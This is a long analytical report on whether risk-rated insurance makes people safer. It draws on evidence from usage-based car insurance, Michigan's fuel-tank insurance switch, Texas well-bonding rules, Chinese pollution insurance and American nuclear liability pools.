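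Hidden claims are a smaller problem here than in workers' compensation, because a liability claim involves another party, who usually wants to be paid. The insurer also handled claims the same way and imposed the same surcharges whether or not the device was in the car, so customers had no more reason to hide a crash during monitoring than afterward. The 30% drop is therefore probably a real fall in crashes.

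Jin and Vasserman expect the effect on the whole population to be smaller, because drivers who declined monitoring may be less able or less willing to change how they drive. More than a quarter of those who started monitoring dropped out, mostly during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. The main analysis counts them as unmonitored. When the researchers instead included everyone who had started, and adjusted for how long each was monitored, the estimated effect was larger.

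### Braking records and fatal crashes

In *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019) followed customers of a usage-based insurance program for up to 26 weeks. Average daily hard brakes fell by 21% over six months, with younger drivers and women improving more. Mileage did not fall, which suggests that monitored drivers drive more carefully, but not less. However, Jin and Vasserman's insurer penalized high mileage, so some of its customers may have driven less.

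Programs like this record only people who join, as Ebert and colleagues point out, so there are no braking data for unmonitored drivers over the same weeks. Some of the 21% improvement could come from seasonal changes or from new customers getting used to a different car. But drivers knew about the device from the first week, and if they became more careful as soon as they plugged it in, a comparison with that week misses that early improvement.

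Reimers and Shiller compared federal records of fatal crashes with the dates when five insurers introduced monitoring programs, which varied by state. Each additional program in a state reduced the number of vehicles from that state involved in fatal crashes by about 1.6%. Surveys suggested that 9% of drivers had enrolled by 2014, when the average state had 2.88 programs, or about 3.1% of drivers per program. If those drivers accounted for the whole reduction, they cut their risk of a fatal crash by 51%, with a 90% confidence interval of 8% to 94%.

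Reimers and Shiller separated the state where a car was registered from the state where it crashed, to distinguish the effect of a tracking program from that of local changes such as better road lighting. Better lighting in Alabama would prevent crashes there, but not crashes that Alabama cars have in Texas. They still found a reduction in crashes in the first few years after a program began.

Even so, the 51% is hard to believe. Jin and Vasserman cite an estimate that monitoring covered less than 4% of the market in 2014. Putting 4% into the same calculation gives a reduction of 115%, which is impossible unless monitored drivers also kept many other cars out of fatal crashes. They also found that, in some states, Reimers and Shiller's data put the start of their insurer's program up to four years too early, largely because the insurer had been running trials there. In those states, hardly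 anyone was being monitored in some of the years that should show the biggest effect.

Reimers and Shiller found no significant effect more than three years after a program began. They attribute this to short monitoring periods, after which drivers relax. This explanation fits Jin and Vasserman's result for individual drivers but is less convincing for a whole state, because new customers kept joining and the number of drivers monitored at any one time may not have fallen.

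*Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, by the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar, argues that tracking could save thousands of lives and estimates that it would reduce fatal accidents by roughly 30%. This estimate is much less certain than Jin and Vasserman's finding of a 30% fall in liability claims, which applies to volunteers while the device was in the car. Ben-Shahar also notes that speed cameras deter speeding only near the camera. Similarly, tracking seems to improve driving only while drivers are being tracked.

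### Money, feedback or being watched?

A driver who joins a monitoring program becomes eligible for a discount, gets feedback and knows that someone is watching. Jin and Vasserman could not separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched. Randomized trials can help separate these effects, because the researchers decide which drivers get discounts, feedback or monitoring.

Ebert and colleagues recruited drivers through social media and recorded their driving with a phone app for six weeks. They then randomly assigned 1,449 of them to four groups for 12 weeks. One group got no feedback or reward, though the app kept recording. The other three got weekly feedback by text message and could earn up to $100 by driving safely. Drivers in two of these three groups were also either assigned a habit to work on or asked to choose one.

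Compared with the group that was only monitored, the other three spent 11% to 13% less time speeding, braked hard 16% to 21% less often, and accelerated rapidly 16% to 25% less often. Focusing on one habit made no significant difference. None of the groups reduced their handheld phone use. The app recorded all four groups, so feedback, money, or both must have had an effect beyond that of monitoring, but it is unclear from the trial which.

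Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, tested feedback and incentives separately. In 2019 they randomized customers of Progressive's monitoring program, and 2,020 finished the seven-week trial. At the time, the program's app measured handheld phone use, but Progressive did not use these data to set premiums. The median driver handled a phone for 216 seconds per hour of driving.

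Some drivers got a weekly message comparing their phone use with that of similar customers. Others could earn up to $50 at the end of the trial but got no messages. Neither approach reduced phone use by itself. Three other groups got both the messages and a reward, and they used their phones 15% to 21% less than a control group that was only monitored. Two of these groups were paid weekly, with the payment presented as money they would lose by using their phones. One of the two could earn up to $100 instead of $50, but the extra money made no difference.

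This result fits poorly with the simple model of a rated premium, in which a bigger discount leads to more careful driving. A modest reward seems to have given drivers a reason to act on the feedback, and increasing it hardly mattered. A $50 difference over seven weeks is too small to rule out a response to much larger sums. But the trial suggests that an insurer that changes only the price, and tells the customer about it months later, may improve driving very little.

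Drivers can also respond to financial incentives when no device tracks their driving. Reimers and Shiller cite a study by Sarit Weisburd, which found that drivers had 25% fewer accidents when an accident would cost them $235 more. That response is large for the money involved, since a driver who has an accident every five years would save only about $12 a year by becoming 25% safer. Bonus-malus scales rely on the same incentive, but as in workers' compensation, claims could fall partly because drivers report fewer accidents.

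In Ebert and colleagues' trial, overall safety scores stayed higher for six weeks after the feedback and rewards stopped. The researchers say this lessens the worry that people drive safely only while monitored. But the app was still recording them during those six weeks, so the trial doesn't directly test how people drive when unmonitored. Jin and Vasserman found that claims went back up after monitoring stopped.

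Both trials measured driving habits rather than crashes, and habits can be easier to fake. Customers in the Progressive trial could tell the app that they had been a passenger on a trip, and those with money at stake had a reason to claim this falsely if they had used their phones while driving. Delgado and colleagues planned a separate analysis that ignored such corrections. A larger Australian trial is meant to measure crashes. It offers novice drivers in four states feedback and a financial incentive over 28 weeks, according to the Shire of Goomalling's *FEEDBACK Trial* (2025). The trial's results were not yet available in January 2025.

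### Why so few drivers join

Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the program that Jin and Vasserman studied. They estimate that the average customer would need to gain $93, or 12% of a year's premium, to accept monitoring. The insurer offered 4.6% off the first six months and about 7% off the next six, or roughly 6% off the first year's premium. The discount continued after that, but many customers probably did not look that far ahead.

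The $93 combines the loss of privacy, the bother of the device, the effort of driving carefully and any mistaken fears about the program, and the study cannot separate them. The figure is higher for riskier drivers, so those with the most room to improve are the least likely to join. *The public health implications of telematic technologies* reports interviews with British drivers, some of whom had refused because they did not want anyone monitoring their speed. One who had accepted called the reward pointless because the saving would come only at renewal, when the driver planned to shop around.

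Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer passes up $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper insurer. If people ignore savings of that size, a discount for monitoring won't persuade many of them. The insurer could instead raise prices for drivers who refuse monitoring, but they calculate that it would lose too many of those drivers to competitors.

The insurer also has little reason to pass on all its savings to drivers. Rivals cannot see the monitoring data, so a driver found to be 30% safer than expected may stay for a discount of much less than 30%. In Progressive's national figures from 2014, claims from its best-scoring drivers came to about 31 cents per dollar of premium, compared with an industry average of 66 cents. In Jin and Vasserman's simulations, an insurer required to share its monitoring data with rivals would offer drivers less to join the program, and fewer would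 join.

Reimers and Shiller's model suggests why an insurer may stop monitoring after a few months. Permanent monitoring is worthwhile for the insurer only if its savings on claims outweigh the customer's burden of driving carefully. Otherwise, the insurer is better off monitoring once to identify the safe drivers and keep them. The insurer's calculation leaves out harm it does not pay for, such as some of the pain and lost wages of people in other cars, so Reimers and Shiller suggest that regulators encourage permanent monitoring. Some insurers already monitor permanently, including Allstate at the time of the study.

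Insurers can also get driving data without asking drivers. Smartcar (2024), a company that sells software for connected cars, describes a dispute in which the data broker LexisNexis bought records of people's trips, speeds and hard braking without their clear consent. Some drivers blamed the records for higher premiums. Secret tracking may help an insurer sort customers by risk, but it can't make people drive more safely if they don't know about it. Such cases could even reduce safety if they make drivers more suspicious of the voluntary programs.

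California does not allow insurers to use any tracked driving data except mileage. Ben-Shahar, writing around 2023, says it was the only state with such a ban, though some others limited how far insurers could adjust prices. Critics of tracking object to the loss of privacy, the unfairness of some scores and the power the data give insurers. Ben-Shahar considers these harms tiny compared with the lives saved. His case would be stronger if the benefit lasted after the device was removed, or if the evidence on deaths were as good as the evidence on claims.

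### Why driving is easy to rate

Driving is one of the risks best suited to practice-based rating. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied spent about $35 on each monitored customer, including the device, data transmission and overheads. It could also test its score quickly. At the average claim rate, the customers in the study would have produced more than 180,000 liability claims in under five years, so the insurer could compare good and bad scorers within months and correct its formula if they crashed equally often. Claims were also small and independent enough that one day's claims could not bankrupt the insurer while it was learning.

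## Fuel tanks and oil wells: compulsory cover for hazardous sites

Drivers usually carry enough insurance to pay for an ordinary crash, but owners of fuel tanks and oil wells can cause damage that costs more than everything they own. Between 1996 and 2002, a fifth of Texas oil and gas producers took in less than about $27,000 a year (in 2010 dollars), according to the economist Judson Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Plugging an exhausted well so that it can't leak into groundwater typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

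When such a producer goes bankrupt, the state or the neighbors bear the cost. The bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet says in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), "If the money is gone, the money is gone." Lawmakers try to prevent this with financial responsibility mandates, which require firms to show in advance that they can pay for harm up to a set sum. A firm can usually do so with insurance, its own assets or a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the firm does not.

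### How the required sum changes the incentive

Suppose a site owner has $100,000, and an accident at the site would cost $1 million. A precaution costing $10,000 a year would lower the yearly chance of an accident from 4% to 2%. It would prevent $20,000 of expected harm a year, but it is worth $2,000 a year to this judgment-proof owner. The table shows how the precaution's value to the owner changes as the law requires more cover. It leaves out the insurer's loading and the effect of the premium on the owner's assets.

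| Required cover | Value of the precaution if the premium follows risk | Value under a flat premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $250,000 | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| $500,000 | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| $1 million | $20,000 | $0 |

With $250,000 of cover, the insurer pays the first $250,000 and the owner still loses their own $100,000. Under a risk-rated premium, the precaution therefore saves the owner 2% of $350,000, or $7,000, which is less than its $10,000 cost. With $500,000 of cover, the saving exceeds the cost. Under a flat premium, no required amount of cover makes the owner more careful.

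A mandate also affects which sites stay in business. Suppose an owner earns $25,000 a year before accident costs. Uninsured, they expect to lose $4,000 a year to accidents, so they stay open. Full cover at a rated premium would cost them $40,000 without the precaution, or $20,000 plus $10,000 for the precaution with it. They would lose money either way, so they close. Society gains from the closure because the site was causing $40,000 of expected harm a year to earn $25,000. However, an insurer that greatly overestimated the risk could also close a worthwhile site. Accidents can therefore fall after a mandate even if no surviving site becomes more careful.

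### Flat fees for fuel tanks

Most underground fuel tanks in the United States are at gas stations. Before 1990, nearly all had a single wall of bare steel, which corrodes. Cleaning up a small leak in the early to mid-1990s typically cost $60,000 to $100,000, and a leak that reached drinking water could force a town to close its wells. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund offering comparable protection. Large fuel companies could instead pass a financial test and insure themselves.

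According to *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011), private cover was scarce and expensive, and station owners protested that many of them would go out of business. Many states responded with funds that typically charged $100 per tank per year and took the rest of their money from a gasoline tax of about one cent a gallon. The fee was the same for a new fiberglass tank and a rusting steel one, and was so far below the expected cost of leaks that practically every owner joined.

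Private insurers charged very different prices for different tanks. The table gives the yearly premiums that three of these insurers quoted in 1997 for a station with three tanks. The typical state fund would have charged $300 in every case.

| Equipment | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiberglass tanks from 1997, double-walled pipes | $1,350 | $825 | $1,320 |
| Bare steel tanks from 1985, with corrosion protection | $3,500 | $1,500 | $2,563 |
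| Bare steel tanks from 1975, without corrosion protection | Refused | $3,800 | $5,610 |

These differences were large enough to affect an owner's decisions. At the insurer Zurich's 2004 prices, replacing three 25-year-old tanks one year early saved about $3,300 in premiums. Yin and colleagues estimate that bringing a $100,000 replacement forward by a year costs the owner about $2,700. Choosing a double-walled tank over a single-walled one cost an extra $2,600 to $3,000 but saved premiums with a present value of more than $5,300 over 30 years. A station insured by a state fund would have saved no premium by doing either.

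The insurers based these prices mainly on a tank's age, material and construction, which they could check without watching how the station's staff worked. Experience rating affected prices less. At Zurich, a past leak or large spill raised the premium by 10% to 20%.

### Michigan switches to private insurance

Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created nearly identical state funds in 1988 or 1989. By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan's legislature faced public opposition to another gasoline tax, so it closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995, tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

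This study is the closest test of risk-rated against flat premiums for a pollution hazard. Owners had to have cover before and after the change, so the study separates the effect of pricing from the effect of being insured. Selection is also a minor problem, because owners didn't choose between the two systems. Safe and risky owners alike used the cheap state fund where one existed, and all of them had to leave if it closed.

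Yin and colleagues used state records on about 236,000 tanks and counted leaks and spills from 1990 to 2003, leaving out 1995.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were phasing out the worst tanks. Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, this comes to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks, which saved about $400 million at an average cleanup cost of $125,000.

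These totals assume that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. But Michigan started with more leaks, so it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. In that case, Michigan would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites under the state fund instead of 2.56, and the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, not 3,200. That is still a large effect, since it lowered the leak rate by about 27%.

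### Other explanations for the fall

Michigan stations that stayed open throughout the study also had about twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois. Federal rules required owners to protect or replace old steel tanks by the end of 1998, so Michigan had more to gain from the deadline. But Michigan's leak rate went from higher than Illinois's in every year through 1995 to lower in most years afterward, and the gap began to shrink in 1996, well before the deadline.

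Owners who knew that the fund was about to close also had a reason to look for leaks and file claims while the state was still paying. The legislature voted in 1994, so leaving out 1995 may not remove all of these extra claims. Any that remain would make the "before" rate too high and exaggerate the improvement.

The data also cannot rule out the effect of some other change in Michigan at about the same time, because the study covers many thousands of sites but only one state that switched. Its margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks but not for unrelated events in one state. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and Yin and colleagues call for studies of those states to check their result.

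Underreporting is less of a worry than in workers' compensation. An owner who hides a leak risks a federal penalty of $11,000 a day. Inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's tanks each year, and the state checks the ground whenever an owner removes a tank. Buyers also test a station's soil before they purchase it. A privately insured owner who conceals a leak can lose their cover and have to pay for the whole cleanup, while one who reports it pays a deductible and a somewhat higher premium.

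Besides tying the price more closely to risk, the switch raised the average price and allowed insurers to refuse the worst tanks. Some insurers also offered discounts to owners who hired particular maintenance firms. The fall in leaks is therefore evidence for private, risk-rated insurance as a whole, and the share of the fall due to the discounts is unknown.

### Safer stations or fewer bad ones?

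The share of Michigan's stations in operation fell from 90% to 34% between 1990 and 2003, almost exactly as in Illinois. But the stations that closed in Michigan had leaked more often than those that closed in Illinois. Yin and colleagues attribute about half of Michigan's extra improvement to the closure of these leak-prone stations.

This half is less certain because the Michigan sites that would later close were already leaking 1.7 times as often as their Illinois counterparts in 1990–94, when both states still had flat fees. Closing them would have helped Michigan more, whatever prompted the closures. Insurance may well have affected the timing, though. In Michigan, where old tanks were expensive to insure, closures were spread over the years before 1999, while many Illinois stations closed abruptly that year, after the federal deadline.

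The other half comes from about 7,000 Michigan stations that operated throughout the study. Their yearly leak rate fell from 8.1 to 3.5 per 100 sites, while the rate at similar Illinois stations fell from 6.3 to 3.7. The Michigan stations also cut their number of tanks by 16%. Their number of tanks over 20 years old stayed level, while the number at the Illinois stations rose by 31%. Nobody kept comparable maintenance records, so the evidence for extra care is mostly that owners removed or replaced old tanks.

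### Texas makes drillers post bonds

A 2001 Texas law required every oil and gas producer to obtain a bond or similar protection. Before the law, many small producers could abandon their wells by declaring bankruptcy. Insurers price the protection according to the producer's safety record and ability to pay environmental costs, according to the American Economic Association. The Texas case therefore compares mandatory cover with risk-rated premiums to no mandate, while the Michigan case compares two kinds of mandatory cover.

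Each producer had to comply with the rule when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. Because the state had already assigned the renewal months, Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare producers that had to post a bond in, say, April with similar ones that did not have to until the fall.

Many small producers left. The table shows the share that exited in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it took effect, with each year running from March to February.

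| Size of producer | Exited in 2001 | Exited in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Boomhower found that most of their oil and gas production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest three-fifths of producers, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with 9% in adjacent years, and the increase was larger for the more productive leases. Some high-cost production stopped, and he thinks it may have done more harm than good.

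Pollution and abandonment fell too. Before the rule, producers that went out of business left about 0.08 orphaned wells (unplugged wells with no solvent owner) for each lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 afterward. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 24% per lease. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs at work, and by 51% compared with the trend in Louisiana, which had no such reform.

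Unlike the Michigan data, the Texas figures do not show how much of the gain came from firms leaving and how much from firms taking more care, but each outcome gives some indication. The drop in orphaned wells concerns firms that were leaving the industry anyway, so it suggests that more of them plugged or sold their wells first. The bond itself probably caused that change in conduct. Statewide blowouts could have fallen because careless drillers left, because better firms took over their leases, or because the remaining drillers took more care. Violations per lease fell by about a third among the smallest 80% of producers. A shift of leases to the biggest firms can't explain that, but the departure of the worst small firms could.

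The estimates for violations and blowouts also count every month after June 2001 as "after" the reform, although no producer had to post a bond until March 2002. Drillers may have become more careful before then because insurers would soon be looking at their records, but the effect of the premium itself is harder to isolate in months when hardly anyone was paying it. No other obvious rule change explains the improvement. Boomhower lists every oil and gas regulation Texas adopted in 2001 and 2002, and the others were mostly procedural.

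### Chinese firms that cleaned up less

Environmental insurance appears to have made some Chinese firms less careful. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *New evidence of moral hazard*, compared firms in places that adopted environmental liability insurance policies at different times. They found that firms put significantly less effort into treating water pollution after adoption, though the decline was smaller where regulators supervised firms strictly.

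This doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because the two studies make different comparisons. Michigan's stations were insured under both systems, and only the terms of their cover changed, whereas Chen and colleagues measured what happened when insurance was introduced. Shavell's theory predicts that newly insured firms will take less care if insurers can't observe how careful they are. Strict supervision would help because an inspector can penalize a firm that has stopped treating its wastewater even if its insurer hasn't noticed.

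A second Chinese study found a large improvement after Shenzhen ordered its electroplating and circuit board factories to buy pollution insurance. In *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang compared these factories with other industries in Shenzhen and with a neighboring city that had no mandate. Environmental violations fell by 0.48 per factory per year, or 72%.

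Only about half of the factories bought the insurance, and insured factories had about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones. The researchers found suggestive evidence that the difference was due to moral hazard rather than to riskier factories buying cover. If so, moral hazard offset a modest part of the gain.

Cassidy and colleagues think that even uninsured factories improved because they expected past violations to raise the premiums they would eventually pay. That is possible, but a city that singles out an industry for compulsory insurance may also make its factories expect more inspections and fines, and uninsured factories could respond to that threat too. The 72% is therefore better evidence for the effect of the mandate as a whole than for the effect of premiums.

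### Why some mandates do more than others

The rules for tanks and wells differ most clearly in the sum they require. A tank owner must have $1 million in cover, eight times the average cleanup cost of $125,000. Bonds for wells are often smaller than the cost they are supposed to cover. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that state bonds were below the average cost of plugging an orphaned well in 11 of 13 states. In 2015, bonds covered only one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). The federal minimum for all of an operator's wells in one state is $500,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). For an operator with 100 wells, that is $5,000 per well, a quarter of what even a cheap plugging job typically costs. The government can demand more from operators with a history of violations, which brings the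 requirement somewhat closer to a risk-rated one.

A low bond gives a producer a reason to put off plugging a well, because forfeiting the bond costs less than plugging. Texas has more than 159,000 inactive wells, and Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports claims that companies pump the bare minimum so that a well still counts as active. The Texas Tribune (2025) described a bill that would set plugging deadlines but let regulators extend them to 2042 for operators who can't afford the work, who are also the operators most likely to leave the state to pay for it.

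Owners can also sell a well before it has to be plugged. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells are especially likely to be transferred to low-revenue firms. Transferred wells then produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. By contrast, the new rule in Texas in 2002 pushed leases from small firms to larger ones. The rule reduced abandonment sharply at first but evidently didn't solve the problem. By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's Orphaned Well Count Continues to Grow* (2026).

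Who provides the cover also matters. A private insurer can't compete with a state fund that charges $300 for cover the insurer sells for $1,320, so a subsidized fund drives out private insurers and the discounts they offer. Washington State tried to avoid this by selling cheap reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to companies that covered tanks, and required them to pass the subsidy on to tank owners. Yin and colleagues did not test whether this system prevents leaks as well as Michigan's does.

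State funds could in principle have used exclusions instead of prices, by refusing to pay for leaks from tanks that broke the technical rules. An EPA official, William Foskett, told Yin and colleagues that states with this power didn't necessarily use it. Owners and legislators had come to regard the payments as an entitlement, and withholding money would have left the pollution in the ground. Any compulsory scheme meant to protect outsiders has the same problem, because denying a careless owner's claim after an accident also leaves the victims unpaid. Michigan's insurers could refuse to cover a bad tank before it leaked, when there were no victims to compensate.

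The American rules for oil spills combine a private guarantee with a flat tax. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, larger ships need a certificate of financial responsibility, which shows that the owner or a guarantor can pay for a spill up to the ship's liability limit. A federal fund, financed largely by a tax on each barrel of oil, can pay for costs above that limit. A guarantor can charge the owner of a badly run ship more for its guarantee, but the tax is the same however safely the oil is transported, so it gives nobody a reason to handle the oil more carefully.

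## Nuclear power: rating reactors with almost no accidents

Insurers have covered American nuclear reactors since 1958 and charge some sites more than others, even though they have far fewer accidents to learn from than Michigan's tank insurers, who had thousands of leaks. The reactor insurers have had one serious accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

### The bargain of 1957

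In the 1950s, electric utilities were reluctant to build reactors because an accident could expose them to enormous claims, and insurers had never covered anything like it. In 1956 a group of insurers formed a pool, in which each company takes a share of every policy. The pool offered $60 million of liability cover at a time when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million, according to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*. (They wrote this report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, and much of its account of insurance comes from the pool.)

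A disaster near a city could cost far more than $60 million, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act requires operators of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. It also caps total liability to the public for an accident, and it originally promised government money on top of the insurance.

The act channels liability to the operator, whose policy covers anyone who may have helped cause an accident, except the federal government. The policy would pay a claim against the maker of a faulty valve, for example. This lets insurers put their capital behind one site instead of dividing it among all the site's suppliers, but the valve maker loses some of its financial reason to make a better valve, unless the operator insists on one. After a severe accident, operators and insurers waive most of their legal defenses,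 so victims have to prove only that radioactive material from the plant harmed them.

Since the mid-1970s, operators have guaranteed a second layer of coverage, which gradually replaced the government's promise to pay for large reactors' accidents. The table gives the 2025 sums from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers' pool | $500 million per site |
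| Second | The operators of all 95 participating reactors, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that the money may run out | The same operators | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed sum |

### Paying for other operators' accidents

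The second layer divides the cost equally among all reactors of at least 100 megawatts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). If an accident cost the public $5 billion, the operators would owe $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident would pay the same amount per reactor as a company with a perfect record.

This gives any one operator a poor incentive, because the owner of a single reactor bears only about 1% of the second-layer cost of its own accident. It bears the same share when the accident is at another operator's reactor, so it gains as much from preventing an accident there as from preventing an equally costly one at its own plant. As a group, operators bear the whole cost of the layer, so they have a reason to pay someone to inspect them all.

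After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. Its inspectors include experienced plant operators, and it shares its criticisms privately with the companies. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to harsh peer review and the involvement of every company's top executives, rather than to federal authority or large penalties. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident, and more than 90% by the late 2000s. This impressive improvement in reliability is only indirect evidence about safety, and the people praising INPO in the article come from the industry.

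The blogger Devanney calls the second layer a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO. The timing only partly supports him. The second layer existed for several years before Three Mile Island without producing anything like INPO, and the accident didn't trigger it, because the claims came to about $71 million and the first layer then covered up to $140 million. Operators also had a reason unrelated to insurance to police each other. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) noted in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* that the number of reactors in operation fell considerably after the accident. A company that expects another firm's meltdown to shut down its own plants will want that firm inspected whether or not it has to help pay the claims.

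Devanney also says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, the threat of being refused insurance probably matters more than any discount, since an operator cannot legally run a large reactor without it.

The operators jointly insure their own property as well. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cover per site for stabilizing and cleaning up a plant after an accident. The only seller is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders. NEIL employs nuclear engineers to help prevent losses. After a large loss it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though it has never done so, according to the credit rating agency AM Best. In 2019 NEIL carried 27% of the risk on the pool's liability policies, so the operators had a collective stake in the first layer too.

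### What moves a reactor's premium

The pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), charged an average of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor in 2025. This is 0.22% of the $500 million policy limit, a ratio known as the rate on line. ANI has too few losses to calculate a price from claims, so it relies mainly on its underwriters' judgment. They consider the reactor's type, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually matter most, because a large reactor near a city could harm more people and property.

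American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) bases part of each reactor's premium on its operating history, which the operator can improve, unlike the reactor's location. ANI compares each reactor's radioactive releases, regulatory performance and abnormal events with those of all the reactors it insures, then gives a credit or adds a charge. It also sends engineers to inspect the sites. According to Trout, ANI uses their findings to set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium.

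In 1981, a site with one reactor paid between $273,000 and $750,000 for liability cover, and $380,000 on average. Chernick and colleagues thought that most of this variation came from size and location, so an operator could probably change only part of it by running the plant better. NEIL sold cover for the cost of replacing a reactor's electricity during a long shutdown, which paid up to $156 million over two years, or about $1.5 million a week. A surcharge that doubled the average liability premium would therefore have cost about as much as NEIL paid for two days of lost power. An operator that could avoid even a short shutdown through better maintenance already had a much larger incentive than ANI could offer.

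Refunds further weaken the financial incentive to be safe. ANI holds about three-quarters of each premium in a reserve for ten years, then returns part of it. The refund is a form of experience rating, but it depends on the whole industry's claims rather than the individual operator's record. In 2018 ANI returned 70% of the premiums from 2008. If it refunds surcharges on the same terms, a careless operator that paid an extra $100,000 in 2008 got $70,000 back, so its penalty was $30,000 plus ten years' interest.

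Most nuclear liability claims come from workers or from neighbors who blame a plant's routine releases for an illness. For workers' claims, ANI charged a flat $67,000 per reactor in 2019 because it saw no clear differences in risk between sites. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that routine exposure had become a more realistic source of losses for the pool, and that ANI's engineers also inspected plants periodically to protect its assets. Any improvement in workers' protection that followed those inspections would be due to them, not to a rated premium.

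### Does the rating change conduct?

Trout reports that ANI's Engineering Rating Factor correlates with the NRC's reports on each plant and with INPO's safety index, which is normally private. This suggests that ANI can tell well-run plants from badly run ones, which practice-based rating requires. However, the three assessments may agree partly because they are not independent. ANI counts regulatory performance when it rates a reactor's operating history, and ANI's *Engineering for Safety* says its inspectors keep in touch with the NRC and INPO to avoid duplicating work.

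Even an independent and accurate rating might not change what operators do. A study could show an effect only by comparing plants whose surcharges changed with similar plants whose surcharges did not, while inspections and regulation stayed the same. Michigan's switch to private insurance allowed such a comparison because Illinois kept its flat fee. The same comparison isn't possible for American reactors because one pool insures all of them, and the NRC, INPO and NEIL put pressure on every operator at the same time.

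Researchers have trouble isolating even the effect of the NRC, whose powers are much greater than ANI's. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines whether public pressure and closer regulatory scrutiny made reactors safer, but acknowledges that its data and methods cannot establish cause. The correlation Trout reports is much weaker evidence about conduct, because it describes how ANI grades plants, not how their operators respond.

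### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout, who wants AI developers to be required to carry catastrophe insurance, argues that nuclear insurers judged the danger better than the government did. By his account, the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, or Rasmussen report, put the chance of serious core damage at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), while the study by Chernick and colleagues showed that insurers' premiums implied a chance of about 1 in 400. He cites a 1992 NRC study as evidence that the insurers were closer.

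Chernick and colleagues were trying to find out what it would cost utilities to insure the dismantling of a reactor after an accident. As one way of estimating the probability, they worked backward from existing premiums. They assumed that 30% of the average $380,000 liability premium paid for expenses, and that major accidents caused 99% of the insurers' losses. They defined a major accident as one that cost the insurers between $25 million and the $160 million limit, and put its average cost at $73 million to $93 million. At the lower cost, the calculation is

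$380,000 × 0.70 × 0.99 ÷ $73 million ≈ 1 in 277.

At the higher cost, the result is 1 in 353. Each of these figures is the probability of an accident multiplied by a factor, *A*, which covers everything else that affects the price, including refunds, investment income and any extra charge for bearing an uncertain risk. If insurers charged twice their expected losses because they distrusted their own estimate, *A* would be 2, and a figure of 1 in 400 would mean that they expected one accident in 800 reactor-years.

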